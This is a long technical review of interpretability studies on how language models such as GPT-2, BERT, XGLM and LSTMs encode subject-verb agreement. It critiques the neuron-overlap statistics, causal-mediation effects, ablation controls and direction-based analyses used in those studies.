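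Intervening on whole vectors can't show how many mechanisms there are, since two different sets of neurons could work at the same position and layer. To find out, an experimenter could measure single-neuron effects at "cars" and compare them with those at "athlete" in "The athlete". If the two sentence structures turn grammatical number into a verb form in the same way, the long-range curve measured at "cars" should resemble the upper part of the short-range curve above the layers where number information reaches "cars". Clearly different curves at this equivalent position would be much better evidence for two mechanisms than the published curves are.

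A further test would be to take the difference between the last-word vectors of "The athletes" and "The athlete" in an upper layer and add it to the vector at "cars". If GPT-2 then assigns a higher probability to "approve" than to "approves", the two structures encode the verb's number in at least partly the same way. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the difference also contains information about the noun "athletes" that doesn't belong at "cars".

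Repeating these measurements in BERT would show what causes the two curve shapes in masked models, because the subject and the mask are separate tokens even in simple agreement.

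## Testing whether the same neurons serve different sentences and languages

Two structures can have identical layer-wise curves without sharing any neurons. Suppose neurons 1 to 50 of a layer each have an NIE of 0.2 for "The mother behind the cars", and neurons 51 to 100 each have an NIE of 0.2 for "The farmer that the parents love". The two curves then have the same height at this layer, although no neuron is in both groups.

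XLNet may be an actual example of this. Its curves had the same shape for every structure, which Finlayson and colleagues took as a sign of a single mechanism. If so, every pair of structures should share many neurons, and to about the same extent. Instead, the structures shared fewer neurons than in GPT-2 or Transformer-XL, and the overlap varied from pair to pair.

### Counting shared neurons

For each layer, Finlayson and colleagues list the top 5% of neurons for each of two structures and compute what proportion the lists share. In GPT-2 Medium, each list has 51 neurons. Two random lists of this size share 2.5 neurons (5%) on average, and rarely more than 6 neurons.

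Mueller and colleagues instead rank all the neurons of a model together and keep the top 30 for each structure. BERT has 9,984 neurons, so two random lists of 30 share 0.09 neurons on average. They share at least one neuron with probability of about 0.086, and two or more with probability of about 0.004. Even two shared neurons out of 30 are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, so a small overlap can be statistically significant. Comparing five structures in one language with five in another gives 25 pairs, and about two of these pairs should share at least one neuron by chance.

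These probabilities assume that every neuron is equally likely to be on a list. But the curves have peaks, so two lists may both come mainly from the same few layers. If both came entirely from one layer of 768 neurons, random lists would share 1.2 neurons on average, and would share at least one about 70% of the time. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers as the real ones would give a fairer estimate of the overlap expected by chance. Mueller and colleagues found almost no overlap in a copy of multilingual BERT with random weights, but that doesn't rule out that shared layers explain the overlap in the trained model, because training may concentrate the effects in a few layers.

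### A similarity matrix built by hand

Finlayson and colleagues also wanted to know whether grammatically similar structures share more neurons. They described each structure by seven features and added up the differences between each pair:

| Feature | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| Whether anything separates subject and verb | 1 |
| Number of tokens between them | 2 |
| Whether there is an adverb | 1 |
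| Whether there is an attractor | 1 |
| Number of the attractor (singular, plural or none) | 1 |
| Whether there is a relative clause | 1 |
| Whether there is a prepositional phrase | 1 |

They subtracted each sum from the largest one to get a similarity, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For example, "The athlete" and "The kids gently" differ by 1 for separation, 1 for the adverb and 0.5 for the single token in between, a sum of 2.5. If the longest gap is the four tokens of "that the parents love", the largest sum for any pair is 6.5, so the similarity is (6.5 − 2.5)/6.5, or 62 out of 100.

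To compare these similarities with the percentages of shared neurons, they added up the absolute differences over all pairs of structures. The total was smallest at layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium (443), layer 15 of 18 in Transformer-XL (510) and layer 8 of 12 in XLNet (486). They conclude that GPT-2 shares neurons between structures in a way that matches human intuitions about syntactic similarity.

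The distance of 443 is hard to interpret without a comparison. If structures with singular and plural attractors count separately, there are nine structures and 36 pairs, and the similarities given by the rules above add up to about 1,340. A layer with no overlap at all would have that distance, which fits the 1,301 reported for the highest layer of DistilGPT-2, where the overlaps are close to zero. A layer that made no distinction between structures, with every pair sharing 35% of its neurons, would have a distance of about 720. GPT-2 Medium's best layer is clearly better than that, differing from the rules' similarities by about 12 points per pair on average.

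However, a similarity of 60 need not correspond to an overlap of exactly 60%. If every overlap were half the hypothesized similarity, the pairs would be in the right order, but the distance would be about 670, hardly better than for the uniform layer. A rank correlation would measure the agreement in order without penalizing the difference in scale.

The reported layers are also the best-fitting of up to 25, so part of the fit comes from selecting them. In DistilGPT-2, the distances for layers 0 to 5 range from 510 to 677 and average about 600. One remedy would be to choose the layer using half of the prompts and measure its fit on the other half. Another would be to shuffle the structure names many times, choose the best layer each time, and count how often its distance is 443 or lower.

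Finlayson and colleagues also had some freedom in building the matrix. They at first gave the number of intervening tokens the same weight as the other features. This made agreement within a relative clause look very similar to agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase, so they doubled the weight to get "more human-like hypotheses". They don't say whether they had already compared the matrix with the neurons. The change separates short-range from long-range agreement more strongly, and the curves divide the same way. The human intuitions are also their own, since they collected no similarity ratings. Reporting the fit with both weights would show how much it depends on this choice.

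### Overlap that follows from the architecture

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so "The athlete", "The athlete gently" and "The athlete behind the cars" have the same vector at "athlete" in every layer, and the same is true of the three prompts with "athletes". If the experimenter changes neurons at the subject, as the shape of the long-range curves suggests, each neuron changes from the same old value to the same new value in all three structures. A neuron that hardly differs between "athlete" and "athletes" will therefore be missing from all three lists. This builds in some overlap between the lists, which can differ only because the rest of the network uses the changed neurons differently in each structure.

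Agreement within a relative clause is the exception, because other words come before the subject, as in "The friend that the lawyers". In Transformer-XL, which also reads from left to right, simple agreement shared many neurons with structures that contain attractors, contrary to the hypothesis of Finlayson and colleagues. This may be because "The athlete" and "The athlete behind the cars" have identical subject vectors, even though they look dissimilar in a table of features.

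Low overlap is just as ambiguous when one of the structures is short-range, because a neuron at the subject can then affect the verb's logits directly as well as through attention. Different neurons may matter for these two routes even if the model has one agreement mechanism. Mueller and colleagues report distinct sets of neurons for short-range and long-range agreement. The difference in routes could explain this result in XGLM, their left-to-right model, but not in multilingual BERT, which predicts the verb at a mask token separate from the subject in both cases.

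### Word pairs, plausibility and shorter words

Neurons with a high NIE might not be specific to grammar. They could help the model predict any word that often follows another, such as "confuse" after "athletes". Mueller and colleagues tested this with English adjective–noun pairs that occur together unusually often, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". They compared the probability of "officer" after "coaxial" with that of "cable", and then gave each neuron the value it has after "police".

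Two more controls used nouns and their typical adjectives, such as "red apple" and "square T.V.". In the short-range control, the model predicted the noun from the adjective. In the long-range control, it predicted the adjective after "The apple is" or "The T.V. is".

In both multilingual BERT and XGLM, the top 30 neurons for these controls overlapped little or not at all with the top 30 for any agreement structure. The agreement structures shared a significant number of neurons with one another, though the number varied. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the neurons are specific to agreement and don't track common word pairs in general, but they add that this isn't conclusive evidence that the neurons specialize in syntax.

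The controls rule out neurons that matter whenever any word changes, but they differ from the agreement prompts in more than grammar. Replacing "coaxial" with "police" changes a different set of values from replacing "athlete" with "athletes", so the lists of neurons would differ even if the agreement neurons only stored whether a noun is plural. A closer control would keep the change from singular to plural but measure its effect on something other than a verb, such as the choice between "itself" and "themselves".

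Another comparison suggests that the neurons partly depend on the words. For each structure, Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 neurons from the original prompts with those from their second set, which has shorter and more common words. If the neurons carried only agreement, the two lists should be nearly the same. The overlap was significant, and higher in XGLM than in multilingual BERT, but it was lower than the overlap between structures with the same vocabulary. Some of the overlap between structures may therefore come from the nouns and verbs they share.

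It's hard to say how much, because ranking neurons by an average over at most 200 sentences is noisy. Even two random halves of the original prompts wouldn't give the same top 30 neurons. A drop in overlap can be evidence of lexical content only if the overlap falls below that between such halves, which Mueller and colleagues don't report.

### The same neurons in two languages

Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 neurons for English with those for French, German and Dutch to see whether multilingual models use the same neurons for different languages. In XGLM, the overlap was significant for all structures. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between agreement across a prepositional phrase and other long-range structures.

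Even in XGLM, the neurons overlapped much less between languages than between structures within one language, so most of them are language-specific. Two languages shared no more neurons for the same structure than for different structures, so the shared neurons don't seem tied to a particular construction. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may handle agreement in general.

English and French shared the most neurons, although English is more closely related to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues point out that English and French share much vocabulary and have similar word order. Given the result with shorter words, shared vocabulary is a serious alternative to shared grammar as an explanation for the overlap. Mueller and colleagues also tentatively attribute the difference between XGLM and multilingual BERT to their training tasks. This is hard to establish from one model of each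 kind, especially since the two also differ in size and training data.

### Units that respond to grammatical errors

A neuron that stores only a noun's number should help a model choose more than verb forms, because number also determines the choice between "this" and "these", and between "itself" and "themselves". In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested whether these kinds of agreement share neurons in seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B.

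They used BLiMP, a collection of minimally different pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. It has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 phenomena, grouped into 12 categories. For every coordinate of every layer's output except the embeddings, they took the absolute value at the last token of each sentence. For each phenomenon, they then used a Welch t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, to measure how reliably this magnitude differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They defined the phenomenon's units as the 1% of coordinates with the highest t-values in the whole model, which is 768 of 76,800 in GPT-2 XL.

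When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for a phenomenon in half, the sets of units found from each half shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with 1% for random sets. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them ungrammatical. The overlap between halves then fell to 1.03%, so the high consistency doesn't come from units that simply have large or variable values. The top-30 lists lack this kind of reliability check.

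To test whether the models depend on these units, Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected them using half of the sentence pairs and set them to zero. They then measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 when random units were zeroed. But the drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, and only 0.76 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is 3.9 points. Phenomena with more consistent units didn't have significantly larger drops.

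The difference from random units also depends on how many units the experimenter removes and how:

| Change | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Top 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Top 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Top 1% set to the mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

The mean in the last row is one number for all units and layers, so it isn't a typical value for any particular unit. It's almost zero for most of the models, so it's a weak check on the first three rows. None of the rows shows that the units are specific to their phenomenon. That would require zeroing the units for, say, subject-verb agreement and finding that this impairs agreement more than other kinds of grammar.

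### What different kinds of agreement share

The main result of Kryvosheieva and colleagues is that different kinds of agreement share more units with each other than with the rest of grammar:

| Type of agreement | Overlap within the type | With other types of agreement | With other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these athletes") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
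| Anaphor and noun ("themselves") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

In most other BLiMP categories, phenomena shared hardly more units with each other than with phenomena outside the category. No unit belonged to all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared one, in Gemma, belonged to 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, and that the models have no units for syntax in general.

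The 40.3% figure for subject-verb agreement, which is relevant to the earlier studies, is an average over pairs of different sentence types that test the same rule, including some with attractors. These pairs share far more units than expected by chance, but fewer than two halves of a single phenomenon do. Shared units and units specific to a construction seem to coexist, as Mueller and colleagues also found.

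As a lexical control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical. The units identified with this contrast had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. This is somewhat lower than the overlap between types of agreement, which they take as evidence that agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it's higher than the 5.7% to 8.2% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of the agreement units may respond to unexpected words of any kind.

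The pattern is less clear in other languages, which the study tested only in Gemma. In Russian, types of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with one another and 16% to 19% with other phenomena. In Chinese, agreement doesn't look like one category. Agreement between nouns and classifiers, the words that link a numeral to a noun, shared 0.5% of its units with the other types of agreement and 2.1% with other phenomena.

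Russian and English agreement shared 10% of their units on average, and Chinese and English agreement shared 2.2%. The two kinds of Chinese pronoun agreement overlapped with English agreement by about 1%, which is the chance level.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units for subject-verb agreement across 57 languages. Languages with more similar syntax shared more of these units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In a comparison of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from none between Tamil and Breton to 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Languages with similar syntax often have similar words too, so shared vocabulary might explain some of this correlation, as it might for the overlap between English and French in XGLM.

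### How these units differ from neurons with a high NIE

Kryvosheieva and colleagues study the same kind of unit as the NIE studies, but they select units by a different property. By the last token of "The athlete confuse", the model has already read the wrong verb, so a high t-value shows that a unit's magnitude reliably differs after an error. The NIE instead measures whether a neuron changes the model's preference before the model has read any verb.

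Taking absolute values can hide a neuron that carries number. Suppose a neuron's activation is −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones. Its magnitude is always 2, so its t-value is zero. If later layers use it to choose the verb, its NIE could still be among the highest in the model. Conversely, a neuron whose magnitude rises slightly but consistently after errors gets a high t-value even if nothing in the network depends on it.

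The results on location differ accordingly. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately, the units for subject-verb agreement were mostly in the final layers, and mostly in feed-forward blocks. GPT-2's long-range NIE curves fall to zero in the final layers. These results are compatible because the first concerns the end of a complete sentence and the second probably concerns the subject.

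### Comparing directions and attention heads

If a model spreads grammatical number over many coordinates, lists of top neurons can fail to reveal shared encoding. Suppose English and French use the same direction in XGLM, and it has small, nearly equal components on 500 coordinates. Noise would then determine which 30 rank highest in each language, and the two lists would have little in common. Solinsky and Pakhomov doubt that single coordinates have their own meaning, and cite a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

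The opposite mistake is to infer a shared code from high overlap. Suppose one structure encodes the plural as (1, 1) on two coordinates and another encodes it as (1, −1), and later layers read each code correctly. Both coordinates have a positive NIE in both structures, so the overlap is 100%. Yet the plural code of one structure has no effect in the other, because the dot product of the two codes is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. To detect this, the experimenter has to insert the code from one structure or language into another.

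Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on four left-to-right models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. At each layer and word position, they trained a direction a, of length 1, on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The intervention replaces only the part of the vector h that lies along this direction:

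h_new = h + [(h_swap − h) · a] a

The researchers then applied a direction learned in one language to sentences in another. It shifted the choice of verb significantly more than it shifted the choice in two controls, one that replaced the verb forms with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" and one that used different grammatical constructions. The shift was larger between languages with more similar syntax. Directions also worked when the researchers replaced the verb forms with new ones, which makes a purely lexical explanation less likely. These models therefore share more of their agreement mechanism between languages than XGLM's short lists of neurons suggest, though XGLM wasn't one of the models tested.

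*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, also avoids a cutoff, in this case by comparing all attention heads. For 29 languages and five families of models, it measures the effect of replacing each head's output and correlates these effects between languages. Languages that inflect their verbs for person and number had similar patterns of effects. English resembled them more in the third person singular, where it marks agreement, than in the other forms.

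The prompts asked for a conjugation, in the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense" followed by a pronoun, so some of the shared heads may help with this task rather than with agreement in ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues also correlated absolute values, so a head that favours the right form in one language and the wrong form in another counts as shared.

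## Changing many neurons at once

The lists of top neurons in these comparisons come from changing one neuron while the others keep their values. A neuron can matter for agreement and still score nothing on such a test. Suppose three neurons each have the value −1 after "The athlete" and 1 after "The athletes". Later layers might follow the majority of the three, or they might favour the plural verb only if all three are 1. Giving some of the neurons their plural values then shifts the logit difference as follows:

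| Rule in the later layers | One neuron changed | Two changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Favour the plural only if all three are 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The three neurons together determine the verb, but each has an NIE of zero under both rules. They are redundant under the majority rule, because changing any one of them leaves the verb the same. Under the other rule, they affect the verb only in combination, like the drug and aspirin taken by Pearl's patient.

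The total indirect effect starts from the plural run and restores one neuron's singular value. It detects neurons that work only in combination. When the shift requires all three neurons to have their plural values, restoring one removes it entirely. Under the majority rule, the other two are enough to keep the shift, so redundant neurons score zero on both the natural and total indirect effects. Only changing several neurons at once can reveal them, but testing every pair isn't practical because GPT-2 Medium has about 328 million pairs at a single position.

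Later layers can also counteract a change. If a neuron raises the logit difference by 2, and an attention head in a later layer lowers it by 1.5 in response, the net shift is 0.5. The neuron's NIE is then 0.65, but it would be 6.4 without the head's response. The NIE measures the net result, so a low value doesn't show that the neuron's own contribution is small. An experimenter could isolate that contribution by repeating the run with the outputs of the later blocks held at their original values.

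*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* shows similar robustness in another task. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". The study removed the directions that carry this information at the repeated name, at the last word, or at both. It scored six models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks two prompts with different answers in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. In five of the models, removing the directions at one position left an AUC between 0.72 and 0.97, while removing them at both lowered it to 0.55 or less. On new sentences, removing them at both gave 0.53 to 0.69. Information at one position can apparently make up for much of the loss at the other.

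Training may encourage redundancy. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, is lower when components share a signal than when one carries it all. One component with a weight of 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while two components with weights of 0.5 give the same total with a penalty of 0.5. The same study trained small networks on modular addition and found that, under continued weight decay, destroying performance required removing more and more directions, while the number sufficient to preserve it stayed stable. The study didn't test whether this also happens with agreement.

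### Adding neurons in order of their effect

Mueller and colleagues ranked all of a model's neurons by NIE and changed the top ones together. They started with the first 96 neurons in the BERT models and the first 128 in GPT-2 and XGLM, then added the next 96 or 128, and continued until they had changed every neuron. At that point the joint effect equals the total effect (TE). They recorded when the joint effect first reached the TE and when it was largest. For simple agreement in English, the results were:

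| Model | Neurons needed to reach the TE | Neurons at the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% (96) | 5.8% (576) |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% (96) | 8.7% (864) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5% (4,480) | 25.0% (6,400) |
| XGLM | 4.5% (1,152) | 16.5% (4,224) |

The BERT models could not score below 1.0%, which is a single batch of 96 neurons, so far fewer neurons might be enough. Their total effects are also often a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-2 and XGLM, which makes them easier to reach. Mueller and colleagues therefore don't compare the first column across the two kinds of model, but they do compare the second, and conclude that masked models encode agreement in a smaller share of their neurons.

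They note that French is an exception. The effect there peaks at 29.8% of neurons in multilingual BERT and 24.0% in XGLM. In Dutch, it peaks at 2.9% in multilingual BERT. This tenfold difference within one model is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the share is generally consistent across languages.

Neither column gives the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the TE. Replacing the subject's whole embedding always reproduces it, and in GPT-2 Medium that takes 1,024 neurons, or 4% of the total. Choosing neurons by NIE rank took more than four times as many. In simple agreement, overwriting the whole output of any other layer, which is also 1,024 neurons, has the full effect too. GPT-2 Medium therefore has 25 non-overlapping sets of neurons that each reproduce the TE, so the percentage of its neurons that encode agreement has no single value.

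The location of the peak is also hard to interpret as the number of agreement neurons. If logit shifts simply added up, the joint effect would rise with each batch of neurons that had positive shifts, however small, and peak where the shifts turn negative. Many neurons presumably have no real role in agreement, and chance alone should give about half of them a slightly positive average shift. The peak should therefore come much later than 5.8%, unless nearly all the other neurons have negative shifts. Counting the neurons with a negative NIE would show whether they do.

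For agreement across a relative clause, the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects in the opposite direction. When the prompts had a singular relative clause, almost every batch of neurons that Mueller and colleagues added in XGLM raised the joint effect. They infer that XGLM encodes long-range agreement across most of its neurons and short-range agreement in fewer.

But the last batches contain the neurons with the lowest NIEs of all 25,600, and some of those NIEs are probably negative. Changing a neuron with a negative NIE alone pushes the model towards the singular verb, but changing it after all the others pushes the model towards the plural verb. The rise is therefore also evidence that neurons work in combination, and that a neuron's NIE may not even predict the direction of its contribution to a group.

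### When some of the neurons have more effect than all of them

In multilingual BERT, the TE for simple agreement is close to 0, so putting a plural subject into the prompt hardly changes the model's preference. But the largest joint effect is about 340, which means that giving only some of the neurons their plural values multiplies y by about 341 on average. If this factor were the same for every prompt, the logit shift would be 5.8.

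A few extreme prompts could account for the average of 340. They are less likely to account for the low TE, because if the swap multiplied y by 1,000 in one of 200 prompts, that prompt alone would raise the mean by 5.

Mueller and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that many neurons in multilingual BERT are highly sensitive to agreement, but a larger number with small negative NIEs cancel them out. These neurons may have this effect because they specialize in something else, such as common word pairs. If this explanation is right, tests that measure only a model's output underestimate how much its neurons respond to syntax.

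This is arithmetically possible, since the 9,120 neurons outside the peak set would have to average only −0.0006 each to cancel a shift of 5.8. Yao and colleagues also found direct evidence of opposition in another model, Pythia-1B, where some neurons at the last word promote the correct verb and others seem to oppose agreement. But that circuit has only eight neurons at the last word, and the explanation for multilingual BERT requires thousands.

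Another possibility is that the intervention puts the model in a state that no sentence produces. With 864 neurons at their plural values and 9,120 at their singular ones, a layer can contain plural values while the layer below it, from which the model normally computes them, still contains singular ones. Suppose two neurons a and b are both 0 for singular subjects and both 1 for plural ones, and a later layer shifts the logit difference by

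6 × max(0, a − b)

In both real prompts, a and b are equal, so the TE is 0. Changing a alone gives a shift of 6 and an NIE of 402. Changing b alone does nothing, so neither neuron has a negative NIE. The large effect appears only because the experimenter changes one of two values that always change together in real text.

A simple test would be to change only the 9,120 neurons outside the peak set. If they oppose agreement and their shifts roughly add, y should fall to about 1/341 of its value. If the peak instead depends on an unnatural mixture, changing only these neurons may have little effect, as with b in the example. The test also creates such a mixture, so a small effect would be easier to interpret than a large one.

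Repeating the ranking for two words unrelated to number, such as "dog" and "run", would also help. A few hundred neurons chosen for their effect on the ratio of those words' probabilities might multiply it by hundreds too. If so, the figure of 340 would mainly reflect how far any set of neurons selected this way can move the output.

Even if some neurons really do oppose agreement, resisting it may not be their function. Suppose a layer computes the logit difference as a weighted sum of 1,000 coordinates, and the swap changes 650 of the terms by 0.02 and the other 350 by −0.02. The full shift is 6, but changing only the 650 gives a shift of 13. As relative changes, these are about 400 and 442,000. The 350 coordinates seem to oppose agreement only because of the choice of axes. With different axes, one coordinate could carry the whole shift of 6 and none would oppose it. In GPT-2 and XGLM,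 the last word's vector feeds the logits almost directly, so selecting only the coordinates that increase the shift could explain much of why their joint effects also exceed the TE.

The result for multilingual BERT is therefore weak evidence that tests of a model's output underestimate how well it has learned agreement. The strong preference for the plural verb appears only in the mixed states, and the TE shows that it is absent when the model reads a real plural subject.

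### Searching for a set directly

An experimenter can also search for a set of neurons without scoring them one at a time. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this for an LSTM, the older kind of network that Lakretz and colleagues had studied. It has 1,300 hidden units. The search changes the vector h of hidden units to

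h_new = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

Here m is a mask with a 1 for each unit to change and a 0 for the rest, b contains the new values, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Training adjusts m and b to make the network prefer the other verb form, while a constraint limits how many units can change. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so De Cao and colleagues let its entries take values in between during training and rounded them afterwards.

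De Cao and colleagues trained the mask on 11,000 template sentences and tested it on 1,000. Changing an average of 5.7 units at the subject reversed the network's choice of verb in 91.5% of cases. When they changed the same units at every word before the verb, two units were enough to reverse the choice in 95.8% of cases. Lakretz and colleagues had already identified one of these, unit 776. The other, unit 79, was new, which De Cao and colleagues take as a sign that testing units one by one had missed part of the mechanism.

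When the intervention was only at the subject, four units appeared in all ten runs of the search, but unit 776 appeared in only two. Unit 776 can therefore have a strong effect without being necessary for the network to switch verbs, as one would expect if several sets of units can each cause the switch.

For comparison, De Cao and colleagues ranked units by a gradient method and set the top ones to zero. Even with 26 units, this reversed only 31.5% of choices. Part of the learned mask's advantage probably comes from the values it assigns rather than the units it selects. These values are mostly close to −1 or 1, the limits for an LSTM hidden unit, and values so far from natural ones may force a choice that the same units wouldn't normally cause. Keeping the same units but giving each its value from the swapped prompt would show how much they affect the choice under natural conditions.

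De Cao and colleagues also conclude that these units have no other discernible role, because changing them barely altered the network's other predictions. Penalizing such side effects had little influence on which units the search found. However, the study used short template sentences, which are unlikely to reveal other roles. The same search should work on transformers, but the study applied it only to LSTMs.

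Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, learned masks over the weights of GPT-2 Small and Medium, one attention or feed-forward block at a time. They trained each mask to select a small part of the block whose output vectors at the last word form two clusters, one for singular subjects and one for plural. This training doesn't use the model's choice of verb. To test the resulting circuit, they removed it and checked whether the model still gave the higher logit to the verb that agrees with the subject, "is" or "are".

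In GPT-2 Small, removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block substantially lowered accuracy on sentences with one attractor, like those used in training, and on sentences with two. Removing random parts of the same size from the rest of the block did not. The circuit's location fits the account in which attention in the middle layers moves the subject's number to the last word. In GPT-2 Medium, the search found no circuit for subject-verb agreement, although it did find one for pronouns such as "themselves".

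Lepori and colleagues warn that their method can't provide evidence that a mechanism is absent, so its failure in GPT-2 Medium doesn't show that the model lacks one for agreement. If several blocks each carry enough information about number, removing part of one block may have little effect. The search could also miss a code that forms more than two clusters.

Damage from removing part of a model doesn't prove much by itself either. Lepori and colleagues trained a small model to compute a² + b and also searched it for a circuit for b², which the task doesn't require. The part they found separated values of b² with 54.9% accuracy, barely better than chance, but removing it still destroyed the model's performance. The result in GPT-2 Small therefore depends on the random controls.

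A stricter control matches the amount of general damage. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) changed about 1% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They chose the neurons whose inputs to the activation function had the least bell-shaped distributions on ordinary text, then set those neurons' negative inputs to zero. Accuracy on grammatical tests fell sharply.

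As a control, Kong and colleagues changed other neurons until the models were equally bad at predicting ordinary text. This took between 20% and 50% of each layer and left grammar largely intact. On eight tests of other abilities in Llama, the control raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for changing the 1% of neurons. The 1% therefore matter especially for grammar. But the intervention doesn't involve a singular or plural counterpart, so it can't show which of these neurons carry number.

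### Neurons, directions and features

If the axes of a layer's vector are partly arbitrary, a single direction may describe agreement more simply than thousands of coordinates. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found an attention head that writes the subject's number along one direction, which several feed-forward neurons then read. The most influential of these neurons promotes plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative.

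In this case, a neuron can also be described as a direction. A feed-forward neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own weights and sums the results, which measures the vector along one direction. A coordinate of a layer's output, the kind of neuron used for the NIE curves, has no such weights that could define a useful direction.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* looks for a small set of directions that control agreement, which it calls a core. It measures the last word's vector on 600 prompts, along with the gradient of a margin, the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". If the rows of H are the vectors, with their mean subtracted, and the rows of J are the gradients, then the singular value decomposition

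H Jᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

ranks patterns of variation by how much the vectors vary and how much the margin responds. The first column of U, multiplied by Hᵀ, gives the most important direction. In all six models, the study kept only this one.

On another 600 prompts, the study measured how often each model gave a plural prompt a higher margin than a singular one:

| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Only this direction kept | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
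|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

Removing the direction lowers the score well below the 0.5 that guessing would give. This is probably because the attractor in the prompts always has the opposite number to the subject, so a model that has lost the subject's number but still has some of the attractor's will tend to choose the wrong verb. The same bias would explain why the models do better when the study keeps only this direction than when it changes nothing.

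These directions all lie in late layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word. In the last layer, the margin is essentially a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, so some direction that controls it must exist. This makes the result for GPT-2 Large less surprising, though one layer earlier its first direction still far outweighed the second. The directions mainly describe how the models turn number into a verb form, and reveal much less about how the models identify the subject.

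The study calls the core shared because the prompts' positions along this direction correlate between models, at 0.62 to 0.94 across different model families. Any direction that separates singular from plural would produce some correlation, but the correlations remained positive after controlling for the number of the subject and the attractor. The study also notes that keeping or removing a direction may put the model in an unnatural state, so using directions doesn't avoid the problem raised by multilingual BERT.

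Sparse autoencoders represent a model's activations with a large set of learned features instead of individual neurons. For each of four kinds of agreement prompt, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built one circuit from such features and another from neurons. Some features in the circuits detected the subject's number, and others promoted singular or plural verb forms. Crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the circuits as more interpretable than random ones.

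Comparing how well the two kinds of circuit reproduce the model's behaviour is harder. An autoencoder doesn't reconstruct a vector exactly, and the study included the remainder in the circuit as an error term. One error term can contain information from many dimensions, so a circuit with a few features and a few error terms may look smaller than it is. The study therefore also tested circuits without error terms.

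The method of scoring components also affects the comparison. *RelP* (2025) used the same autoencoders on Pythia-70M but replaced the gradient method with relevance patching. The selected components then reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully, both for neurons and for features without attention and feed-forward error terms. A poor ranking may therefore be part of the reason a circuit needs many neurons, as it was for GPT-2 Medium's 4,480 neurons.

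Arora and colleagues, who found that about 100 feed-forward neurons can control agreement, also examined a larger circuit with 500 components. Its neurons at the subject and at the preposition after it were in the middle layers and mostly encoded the noun's number. Those at the last word were in very late layers and encoded the verb's number. Yao and colleagues also found agreement information at the preposition between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, outside their circuit of 18 neurons and one head. They don't regard that circuit as the complete mechanism.

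Single neurons can still be hard to label. One neuron in the larger circuit of Arora and colleagues does more than affect English verbs. It responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns.

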